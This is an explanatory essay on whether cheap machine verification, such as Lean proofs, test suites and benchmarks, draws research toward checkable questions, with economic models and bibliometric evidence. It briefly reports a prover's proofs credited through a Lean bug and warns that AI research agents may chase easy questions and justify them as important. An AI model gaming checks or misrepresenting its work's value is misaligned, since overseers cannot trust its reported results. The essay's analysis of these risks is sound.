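# The streetlight effect: does cheap machine checking pull research toward what machines can verify?

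## What the streetlight effect is and what machines can check

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easiest instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a while, the policeman asks whether the keys fell there. The man says he dropped them in the park, but is looking under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

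The joke is about a century old. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports a version from the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, the earliest then known. In it, a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square tells a police officer that he lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching in the square because "the light's better up here". The more familiar version has a drunk looking for his keys. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan turned the story into a warning for social scientists, "the principle of the drunkard's search". The linguist Noam Chomsky has told it with a milder moral, that science looks under the lamp because it has no other choice. Both readings can be right. Searching in the dark may find nothing, and sometimes the keys did fall near the lamp. The bias exists only when people choose where to look by the light and not by the odds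 of finding the keys.

The light can be existing data, a cheap instrument, a familiar method or, more recently, automatic checking. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a result without human judgment, and a question is checkable if a verifier can accept or reject proposed answers to it. Computers now check formal proofs, programs and benchmark answers at almost no cost. Other work is hard to verify, meaning that only slow expert judgment or later events can settle its worth. The worry is that effort goes to the checkable questions whether or not they are the important ones. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes a related danger: without an objective standard of scientific value, AI systems that do research may pursue easier questions and then justify them as important. That justification makes the bias hard to spot.

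### What each kind of check certifies

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Its small core program, the kernel, takes a formal statement and a proof of it, and accepts the proof only if it derives the statement from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file relies on. No reader has to follow the argument, which can be very long. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), language models reworked Lean proofs until a validator accepted them, and one accepted attempt ran to 7,124 lines.

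A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly a valid proof of the formal statement. But according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish only that a statement has a proof, "not whether it is the intended statement". A formal statement that does not say what the mathematician meant is called a misformalization, and it is easy to write one. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can therefore change its meaning without any error message. Contradictory hypotheses are a worse problem because anything follows from them, so the kernel correctly accepts a trivial proof of a theorem that applies to no case at all.

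In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such defects in five widely used collections of Lean problems. They ran automatic checkers over 13 variants of the collections, roughly 10,000 statements, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checkers certified the defect, for instance by producing a counterexample. Several variants are copies or subsets of one another, so these figures are not an error rate. They do show that researchers can train and rank systems on statements that nobody has read closely enough.

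Research problems have the same trouble. Moalla and colleagues gave their system 236 targets that the collection Formal Conjectures listed as open. It proved eight. It also produced short disproofs of several statements that turned out to be misformalizations, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Anyone would be suspicious of a short disproof of such a famous conjecture, but one of an obscure conjecture might pass for a discovery until an expert reread the statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, sorts misformalizations by whether the fault lies in the translation, in an original that lacks detail, or in an original that is itself not as intended. Formalizing can also improve a problem, as when repeated attempts to state Erdős Problem 978 in Lean led to a refinement of the informal version.

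The kernel can also have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that a serious enough bug would let a user prove a false proposition, and from it every other statement, but calls such bugs rare. Lean's developers recommend a stricter tool for proofs that may be deliberately deceptive. It can check the same proof with several independently written kernels. Proving the wrong statement is a more pressing problem than a kernel bug.

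A test suite is a weaker check that covers far more kinds of work. It is a set of small programs, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows that the code behaves correctly on that input, but not how it behaves on other inputs or whether anyone would want to maintain it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. All of the changes passed the tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. This gives a good idea of how much a test suite leaves out. It is a poor guide to what current agents can do, because the agents studied dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

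Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so a solution built differently can fail them even if it works.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system solves. Often a kernel or a test suite marks each task, so faults in that check also affect the benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defective statements raised the scores of theorem-proving systems in some cases and lowered them in others. The score also doesn't show how much work went into it. Moalla and colleagues compare two systems that both report results for a single attempt, but one system's attempt allows up to 16 revisions of a proof plan and the other's allows 50 rounds of work. Even a score without these problems is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the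 thing one cares about. Although an accepted proof does prove its statement, a high score on competition problems is only evidence of mathematical ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the problems represent the rest of mathematics.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) arranges the available checks on a ladder of eight rungs, by soundness and by how hard it is to pass without being correct. Formal verifiers are at the top, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Human experts are sixth, because a system can mislead them, and a model's assessment of its own work is last. The ladder ranks checks rather than fields, and a single project can include both checked and unchecked work. When an AI system runs a telescope, for example, follow-up observations may confirm its choice of target while nothing checks its interpretation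 of the spectrum. A shift toward checkable work can therefore happen within one project, without anyone changing fields, if choosing targets gets attention at the expense of interpretation.

No level in such a hierarchy of checks tests whether the question was worth asking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that an automated research system could pass every level without corrupting its evaluator and still be excellent at answering a question worth abandoning, because "the hierarchy takes the question as given". Experts can be fooled, but they can also object that a correct answer is useless.

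### Why cheap checking pulls

The generator-verifier gap is the difference between how hard an answer is to find and how hard it is to check. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand can try the primes in order, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will reach the first factor, 83, on the 23rd try. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The difficulty of finding the factors depends on the method, and someone who notices that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) will find them sooner. The gap is much wider for larger numbers. If the factors are two 20-digit primes, trying primes in order takes more than 10¹⁷ divisions, while checking the answer still takes one long but routine multiplication.

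When answers are much easier to check than to find, and the check is automatic, a search can succeed even if almost every attempt fails. The longest accepted attempts that Moalla and colleagues report took up to 1,123 rounds of failure and reflection, or up to 95 hours of active work, and nobody had to read the failures. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) recommends AI for research on the performance of computer systems because it is easy to measure whether a new way of distributing tasks among machines is faster and to confirm that it drops no tasks. It concedes that some of this checking relies on simulators, and that it is hard to build one that is accurate but takes little compute.

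For other questions, checking an answer is harder than producing one. Someone can write an essay on what caused a war in an afternoon, and historians may argue for decades over whether it is right. A thousand such essays from a machine would burden historians, whereas Lean's users could check a thousand candidate proofs with only some computing time. So as answers become easier to generate, verifiers become more valuable, and researchers are more tempted to pick questions that come with one.

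### Drift, Goodhart's law and crowding out

Complaints about this temptation tend not to distinguish three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Drift means that researchers shift effort toward checkable questions for reasons other than the questions' importance. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Crowding out means that greater rewards for checkable research reduce the amount of hard-to-verify research.

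Drift and crowding out can occur separately. In an invented field of 100 researchers, 40 start out working on checkable questions and 60 on hard-to-verify ones. Ten years later the field has grown to 200, with 120 on checkable questions and 80 on hard-to-verify ones. The checkable share has risen from 40% to 60%, which may be drift, but hard-to-verify research has still grown by a third. Suppose instead that the field stays at 100 and ends with 60 on checkable questions and 40 on hard-to-verify ones. Hard-to-verify research has now lost a third of its people. If they moved because checkable work was better rewarded, that is crowding out. It would still be crowding out if the checkable questions had been the more important ones all along, though in that case there would be no drift.

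Goodhart's law can apply without anyone moving. The same 40 people can stay with the same benchmark and learn to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a certain command report success even though the kernel had never checked a finished proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to that bug. They conclude that systems trained by reward will exploit any loophole that raises the reward. Three proofs are too few to establish that for every loophole, but they show that a score can mislead even when the kernel is sound.

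The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem can worsen another. Repairing a benchmark so that its score means more is the right response to Goodhart's law, but it also makes the benchmark more attractive to work on. Setting aside money for hard-to-verify research would counter crowding out but would not fix a flawed benchmark.

### What would count as evidence of drift

A large share of checkable work is not evidence that research has drifted toward what machines can verify. Researchers may study the speed of computer systems because faster systems are worth having. Checkable questions may also be more tractable, so a year spent on them yields more, and easier checking will make some of them more tractable still. In that case, moving toward them is sensible. Any count made today also understates hard-to-verify work, because a checked proof enters the record at once while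 a conceptual advance may wait decades for recognition.

Showing that machine checking changes what people study requires a comparison with what they would have studied otherwise. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI methods depend on numerical signals and so push science toward problems that researchers can quantify. It cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers and holds that AI tools speed up established fields while the range of questions narrows. This pattern is consistent with drift toward checkable questions, but it could also appear if the scientists who took up AI were already working on data-rich questions, which are not always checkable.

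*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence from an online experiment. Groups of players chose twice among five projects and saw everyone's results between the rounds. Control groups started with no information about the projects' values, while other groups learned the value of one project in advance. When that project was middling, groups earned 5% less than the controls and were 56% less likely to find the best outcome, because too many players settled for the project they knew about.

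Outside the laboratory, the economists compared 3,864 diseases. Those with a promising but second-rate gene on record before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a major breakthrough afterwards than those whose early candidates had all looked poor. Nobody had randomly assigned scientists to study particular genes, so the economists also used a source of chance variation. Genes that humans share with mice are cheaper to study, and scientists tend to study them first, but how much those genes matter varies from disease to disease, more or less by chance. A comparison based on these genes confirmed the result. The study tested the effect of earlier data, though, and a verifier may not affect researchers in the same way.

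The comparison is easier with AI systems, since the same agents can start the same project twice. Du and Chung asked groups of agents to investigate how a game-playing program plans ahead, and counted how many of an existing paper's findings they recovered. In some groups, a supervising agent kept the others on their chosen direction for a minimum period, and regular prompts made them reconsider whether their work mattered. These groups recovered 75.8% of the findings, compared with 57.9% for groups without both measures. Agreement with one human paper is only a rough measure of importance. The agents also had no automatic verifier to satisfy, so the result concerns easy questions in general rather than machine-checkable ones.

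A test of machine checking itself would need cases where some questions became checkable for reasons unrelated to their importance. Mathlib, the main shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, could supply such cases because it covers some branches of mathematics much better than others. Suppose a definition entered the library because one volunteer liked it, and mathematicians then moved to the questions it made checkable and away from equally important related ones. That would be drift toward what machines can verify.

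## How cheaper checking changes what researchers choose, in theory and in data

A mathematician can switch to a checkable question because it brings more credit, more money or faster publication, even if they don't think it is more important than the old one. Economists have a standard model of this kind of choice.

### One researcher, two kinds of work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties if the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the test measures those skills perfectly. Rewarding one task makes people work harder but draws their attention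 away from other tasks, so a fixed wage is sometimes better.

A simplified version fits research. A researcher puts effort t₁ into checkable work, which earns b per unit, and effort t₂ into hard-to-verify work, which is worth v per unit to the researcher. The value v may come from curiosity or from a reputation that builds slowly. The researcher chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

b·t₁ + v·t₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − γ·t₁·t₂

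The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last. The number γ (gamma), between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. Time spent on one makes the other harder if γ is positive and easier if γ is negative, as when a checked lemma helps a theorist decide which idea to pursue.

At the best choice, a little more effort on either task earns exactly what it costs:

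b = t₁ + γ·t₂ and v = t₂ + γ·t₁

The first equation gives t₁ = b − γ·t₂. Putting that into the second gives v = t₂ + γb − γ²·t₂, and therefore

t₂ = (v − γb) / (1 − γ²)

The same steps give t₁ = (b − γv) / (1 − γ²).

Cheaper checking raises b, because a checked result earns credit sooner and more surely. Institutions may raise it further. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that academic evaluation most easily counts the indicators that rise when researchers adopt AI. With v = 1, raising b from 1 to 1.5 has these effects:

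| γ | b | Checkable work, t₁ | Hard-to-verify work, t₂ | Checkable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 53% |

Whether hard-to-verify work shrinks or grows depends on the sign of γ. If the two kinds of work compete, hard-to-verify work falls by half, and at b = 2 it stops. If they help each other, it grows from 2 to 2.33.

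The checkable share, in the last column, rises in all three cases, and the algebra shows that it does so for any γ between −1 and 1. So, as in the invented field of 100 researchers, we can't tell crowding out from expansion by a rising share alone.

The model does not determine γ, which probably differs between people and between fields. Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis assumes that only total effort matters to the worker. This corresponds to γ = 1, where all effort goes to whichever task is rewarded more. That assumption seems too pessimistic for a theorist who uses a proof assistant to test definitions, but about right for someone with one free afternoon a week.

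A funder who values both kinds of work might want to hold b down. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best reward, which with the costs above becomes

b = (B₁ − γB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − γ²))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the funder's benefits from a little more of each kind of work, σ² is the random error in measuring checkable work, and r is the researcher's dislike of risk. Set B₁, B₂ and r to 1 and γ to 0.5. The best reward is then 0.29 if σ² = 1, and 0.5 if checking removes all error. The funder should set the reward below the work's value, because the reward pulls effort from the other task, but raise it as checking improves. So even a sensible funder may cause some crowding out, and a rise in b doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake.

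The model has only one researcher, so it leaves out newcomers, who could increase checkable work without anyone abandoning the other kind. It also leaves out AI labor. An agent's thousandth failed proof uses computing time but hardly tires the researcher, which should bring γ closer to zero, although someone still has to pick the questions and read the results. A researcher who needs only a certain number of papers might also spend the time saved on something harder. Finally, v may not stay fixed, because hiring committees that get used to quick, certain results may become less patient with slow ones.

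### When a mediocre option does harm

Researchers also learn from one another, which can narrow a search even when nobody is short of time. Hoelzemann and colleagues, whose five-project experiment gave some of the best evidence for the streetlight effect, modeled how it happens. The model has the same two rounds, and any number of players can collect the full value of the same project.

The paper's example has five players and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 70%, 6 with probability 10% and 15 with probability 20%. If nobody knows any project's value in advance, each player tries a different project in the first round, and in the second they all take the best one they have found. On average each earns 3.6 in the first round and 11.0 in the second, or 14.6 in all.

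Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns a certain 12. A lone explorer can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total, so everyone stays with the known project and nobody finds a 15. Each player earns 2.6 less than they would have without the information. Their choices are still sensible. If four of them had explored the four hidden projects, even those four would have averaged 14.9, but each would have done better still by staying with the known project while the others explored.

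Data on a mediocre option therefore hurts discovery when the option is good enough that a player has no reason to explore alone, but poor enough that the group would gain from exploring. This happens when big prizes are rare enough to deter a single player but common enough that several players exploring would probably find one. The data does no harm if the option is poor, because players ignore it, or if it is the best kind, because they are right to take it.

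The experiment tested this on 180 people, who searched mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds. Showing them a ruby, the gem of middle value, cut the share of unknown mountains they explored by 39 percentage points. Showing them a topaz made no significant difference. The effect also depended on how many players could profit from the same mountain. When only three could, a visible ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by 24 points instead of 56, an estimate that was only marginally significant. When only the first player to arrive could profit, the effect disappeared.

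Rivalry also affects which machine-checkable problems researchers choose. Whoever first proves a famous conjecture gets most of the credit, while many groups can publish improvements on the same benchmark. By this logic, researchers should herd more on benchmarks than on any single open problem.

In the economists' genetic data, Tangier disease and Gardner syndrome received similar numbers of publications, but scientists found the cause of Gardner syndrome eight years earlier. In 1982 they found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. They concentrated on that gene and found the real cause, a different gene, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

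The paper's statistics are less striking than its abstract suggests. The abstract gives a 16-point loss after a second-rate early discovery, but the loss is 10.5 points in the main regression, which covers 4,760 diseases. The delay is 2.8 years in the introduction and 1.7 in the main regression. The loss is 16.5 points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest investigators and not significant in the quarter with the most, as the theory of rivalry predicts.

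The check based on genes shared with mice adds little to the claim that a second-rate lead is worse than a poor one. It gives a loss of 60 points, but it compares diseases that had a second-rate early gene with all the others, including those that had already had their breakthrough. The ordinary regression and the group sizes already imply a gap of roughly 54 points on that comparison. Tracking each disease over time gives better support. The number of new genes explored per paper dropped by 24% after a second-rate discovery, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

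A verifier lets researchers recognize success but doesn't guarantee it, so it is not quite like a visible ruby. The two are most alike for questions that are both checkable and easy, where a modest result is nearly certain.

### Convenient proteins and neglected genes

Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, describes how Phaser, a program introduced in 2003, made some protein structures easier to solve. Phaser helps biologists work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from X-ray data, but only if they already know the shape of a close relative. Kim (2023) compared families of proteins that had a known member with families that had none. After Phaser arrived, the number of solved structures rose by 7% in the first group relative to the second. The rise was larger among structures that never appeared in a journal article and that no patent cited. Biologists did more of what the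 software made easy, and some of that work seems to have mattered less, though these are crude signs of unimportance.

Clancy also reports a more reassuring result from Tranchero (2023), which studied what drug developers did after researchers linked a gene to a disease. About 85% of the links failed to replicate in later studies. Even these false links drew extra patent applications, between 0.07 and 0.15 a year for each pair of gene and disease, but true links drew 0.5 to 0.7. The published links did influence what developers worked on, but developers were much better at telling good leads from bad ones than the streetlight effect would predict.

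Convenience can strongly influence what researchers study. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, predicted the number of papers on each human gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length and the amount of its protein in cells. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true counts, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Just 15 features did nearly as well. Biologists had long suspected that these features affect how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods. When the researchers added the number of papers on related genes in animals such as mice, the correlation rose to 0.87.

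Genes that are easy to study are, to some extent, the important ones. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as harm when a mutation disables them, but they received 13 times as much attention. The features also predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health better (a correlation of 0.70) than known links to disease did (0.43).

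History explains part of the gap. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. By then scientists had instruments that measured thousands of genes at once, so difficulty measuring the other genes was no longer a good reason to neglect them. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that neglected genes often turn up as hits in these broad experiments, but scientists then leave them out when they write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes the same neglect during the pandemic of genes that broad experiments had flagged but few people had studied before.

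Although none of this concerns automatic verifiers, it suggests that an early advantage in convenience can last for decades, and that making the rest of the field easier to study may not be enough to get researchers to study it.

### Does AI narrow the range of topics?

The best-known evidence on narrowing is about AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. Its classifications agreed well with experts' labels, and it found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

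Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's center to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

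The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, though people often repeat it as if science as a whole had shrunk by that much. Adding a small, more concentrated group of papers to the literature doesn't remove anything from it. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and the scientists who took up AI may have had narrower interests to begin with.

Some of the gap may also come from the comparison itself. Papers that share any technique, such as electron microscopy, probably cover less ground than papers in general. AI papers also share words in their titles and abstracts, which the model used to identify them, and similar wording can make papers appear closer together even when their subjects differ. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other new technique would be a better test.

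Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, analyzed 227 million works in 46 fields and also found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics. They used a different method to identify AI papers but the same database, OpenAlex, so the replication is only partly independent. In about 350,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE, they detected AI methods in 2.1% from the abstracts alone and in 7.6% from the full text. Studies based on abstracts therefore mostly describe papers that mention their use of AI in the abstract, and these could be more alike than other AI papers.

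Other studies point the opposite way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI adoption with more novel papers, though the effect depends heavily on how researchers use AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models help researchers discover a more diverse set of earlier work. These results need not conflict with narrowing, since individual papers can combine unusual ideas while clustering in the same areas. Narrowing is also not always bad, as Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) notes about the Nature paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can help replication and speed up practical solutions.

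The finding may also soon be out of date. Most of the AI in those 41.3 million papers was older machine learning. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes models by the economist Gans in which moderately capable AI fills in gaps between known results and so draws scientists toward incremental work, while highly capable AI makes more novel work attractive. If Gans is right, data from the earlier period are weak evidence about the current one.

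Hao and colleagues measured AI use rather than machine checking, which is the study's main limitation for this question. Among the explanations they tested for where scientists adopt AI, data availability stood out, while funding and a topic's earlier impact hardly mattered. But a field can have plenty of data and no verifier. A hospital may hold millions of patient records, yet no program can check whether a pattern in them reveals the cause of a disease. The study also excluded mathematics and computer science, the fields where verifiers are strongest.

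### A surge in mathematics

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) is about mathematics. One of its section headings, "Verification changes the production function", means that automatic checks let researchers generate many attempts and keep the good ones. Economists use "production function" to describe how inputs such as time and equipment turn into output.

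In the model of the two kinds of work, this lowers the cost of checkable work as well as raising its reward. The effect on hard-to-verify work again depends on the sign of γ. If b and v both equal 1 and the cost term ½t₁² falls by a quarter, hard-to-verify work drops from 0.67 to 0.5 when γ = 0.5 and rises from 2 to 2.5 when γ = −0.5.

From January to August 2026, the mathematics section of the preprint server arXiv listed 47,127 papers, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. Other fields grew too, so Nee and colleagues built a comparison from a weighted mix of 18 other sections that had tracked mathematics closely until the end of 2025. The mathematics total was 11.9% above this comparison. They say this measures the size of an unusual surge, not how much of it AI caused.

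Of 30 subfields, 29 grew. Combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, grew by 57.4%, the fastest of any large subfield. This is consistent with checking driving the surge, because programs can test many combinatorial constructions directly, but the count doesn't separate checkable papers from the rest. There is also no sign in the count that combinatorics grew at the expense of other subfields, though mathematicians within each subfield may still have moved toward easier questions.

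Some of the growth came from newcomers, whom the model of a single researcher can't represent. The number of active authors rose by 17.2%. The number who had at least five papers in the eight months but none in the same months of the previous two years rose from 90 to 267.

Nee and colleagues point out that if researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the attention available for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. A checked proof needs less of that attention to establish its correctness, but a conceptual paper needs as much as before. More manuscripts could therefore make hard-to-verify work less rewarding, even for researchers who never use a verifier.

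## What happened when scientists were judged by countable output

The shortage of reviewers is much older than AI. A government that funds dozens of universities can't read everything their researchers write. It can pay experts to read a sample, but, as Schneider points out in *Publications or Citations*, large panels are very expensive. They also leave senior scientists less time for their own research. Many governments therefore pay universities partly for things they can count, such as papers or citations.

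Governments usually pay universities, not individual scientists, so universities have to pass the incentive on to their researchers. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018), in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior*, cite a study which found that Australian universities overwhelmingly copied the government's indicators into their internal rules. Researchers who want money or promotion then have a reason to change what they write and where they submit it.

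### Campbell's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programs, described what people now call Campbell's law. He wrote that the more a number is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". The first claim resembles Goodhart's law, and the second adds that the work itself can get worse, along with the measure of it.

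Some of Campbell's examples involve cheating. In Texarkana, a school program paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Other examples involve no dishonesty, but the incentive still produces a streetlight effect. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

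Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that achievement tests could be good indicators of what schools achieve, as long as teachers taught for general competence and not for the test.

### Paying for papers in Australia

Australia is the best-known case in science. From 1995, its formula for dividing research money among universities included a count of their publications. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculated that a refereed article earned its university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, and that a book earned five times as much. The amount did not depend on the journal, so an article in Nature earned no more than one in a journal that was rarely cited.

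Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She tracked the Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group. The universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993, and the table shows how their share changed before and after around then.

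| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler checked several other explanations. Institutions that had recently become universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO, which the formula did not cover, had no similar turning point. Nearly every field of university research had one, and in most fields the least cited journals gained the most.

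These figures could be good or bad news. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers, 25 in each group, and that papers in the four groups average 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. The mean is 3.75 citations per paper. If output then grows by the percentages in the last column, the country publishes about 150 papers and the mean drops to 3.33. But total citations rise by a third, and the country publishes more papers in the best journals than before. Some Australians made this argument when Butler's data came out. She replied that the government had meant the formula to reward quality, and publication counts don't measure quality.

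A year earlier, Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* had made a stronger claim. Australia's share of the papers in the index had risen by 25% in a decade, but its rank in citation impact among 11 developed countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. Butler attributed the trends to a growing culture of evaluation in which funding depended on publication counts.

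That explanation fits the dates poorly, because Australia had already fallen to tenth place two years before the formula began counting papers. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australia had increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research, as measured by citations. In their view, if paying for output affected quality at all, the effect was positive.

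Butler replied that universities knew the formula was coming and had changed their behavior well before it took effect, according to Purnell's (2019) summary in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*. She agreed that they had published more in high-impact journals, though the increase was smaller than in low-impact ones. She also objected to treating papers in low-impact journals as low quality.

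In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) asked how two analyses of the same country could reach opposite conclusions. They did so partly because Butler's quarters rank journals, while the later analysis could use citations to individual articles, and a good article can appear in an obscure journal. The two sides also dated the effect differently. The early 1990s count as part of the period after the policy if universities reacted in advance, as Butler argued, but otherwise most of her evidence on declining impact comes from before it.

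Both sides of the dispute accept Butler's finding that universities published more, and the contrast with hospitals and government laboratories makes the funding system a likely cause. Her finding that the increase was greatest in little-cited journals also holds up, but the claim that the formula made Australian research worse does not. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations and evaluation, adds that a national trend alone cannot settle such questions, because other things change at the same time. Settling them requires tracing the effect from the policy to researchers' behavior, and from there to the national figures.

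In 1999 the government proposed to stop counting publications because it suspected that the count had increased their number at the expense of quality. The universities' association objected that no other measure of quality met all the requirements for funding the whole sector, and the government gave in. More than half of the universities were earning a larger part of their grant from publications than the funding formula's nominal 10%, but Central Queensland University complained that collecting and verifying its list of publications cost more than the list brought in.

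### Changing what the count rewards

Norway's government also decided to pay for publications, but the designers of its system knew what Butler had found. They divided journals and publishers into two levels. A paper earned more points in the upper level, which contained the leading journals and publishers and accounted for about a fifth of the world's publications in each field. When researchers from different institutions wrote a paper together, their institutions had to share its points.

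Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared Norway and Australia. Norwegian researchers published more after the change, as the Australians had, but they did not shift toward the least cited journals, and their average citation impact stayed about the same. Van den Besselaar and Sandström replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the 2016 paper's evidence contradicts its conclusion that Norway's system worked better. If they are right about Australia, the Australian system did little damage that Norway's could have avoided.

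Indonesian researchers seem to have shifted toward conference papers in response to having their publications counted. Government guidelines from 2012 onward encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources, but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are usually quicker to write and easier to get accepted. Purnell found that the proportion of conference papers in Indonesia's output rose far above the global norm, which happened in no other country in Southeast Asia. He used proportions because the databases were adding conferences at the time, so a simple count would have risen anyway. The timing of the rise fits the guidelines, though Purnell presents them only as the likeliest explanation.

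### Citations in Italy

Counting citations instead of papers should make it harder to benefit from work that nobody reads. In 2011 Italy introduced rules that made important career steps for academics depend on bibliometric indicators, including citations. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) studies the effect using a measure called inwardness, which is the share of citations to a country's research that come from its own researchers.

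Suppose a country's papers receive 1,000 citations, 200 of them from inside the country, so its inwardness is 20%. If its researchers then cite themselves and their friends 100 more times, inwardness rises to 300 out of 1,100, or 27%. The country's citation total also grows by 10%, even though foreign scientists find its work no more useful than before.

Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with other large research countries and found that its trend changed in the years after the new rules. They think the most likely explanation is that Italian scientists cited strategically, citing themselves and forming citation clubs whose members cite one another. Writing in Times Higher Education, they called the sharp rise in Italy's citation impact essentially a mirage. Italy's evaluation agency had seen the same years as a gradual move toward higher standards.

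However, inwardness doesn't show whether a given citation was strategic. It also rises if a country's scientists publish more papers, work less with foreigners or move into topics of national interest, and they could do any of these in response to evaluation without gaming it. The comparison with other countries makes a general change in citation habits an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to Italy.

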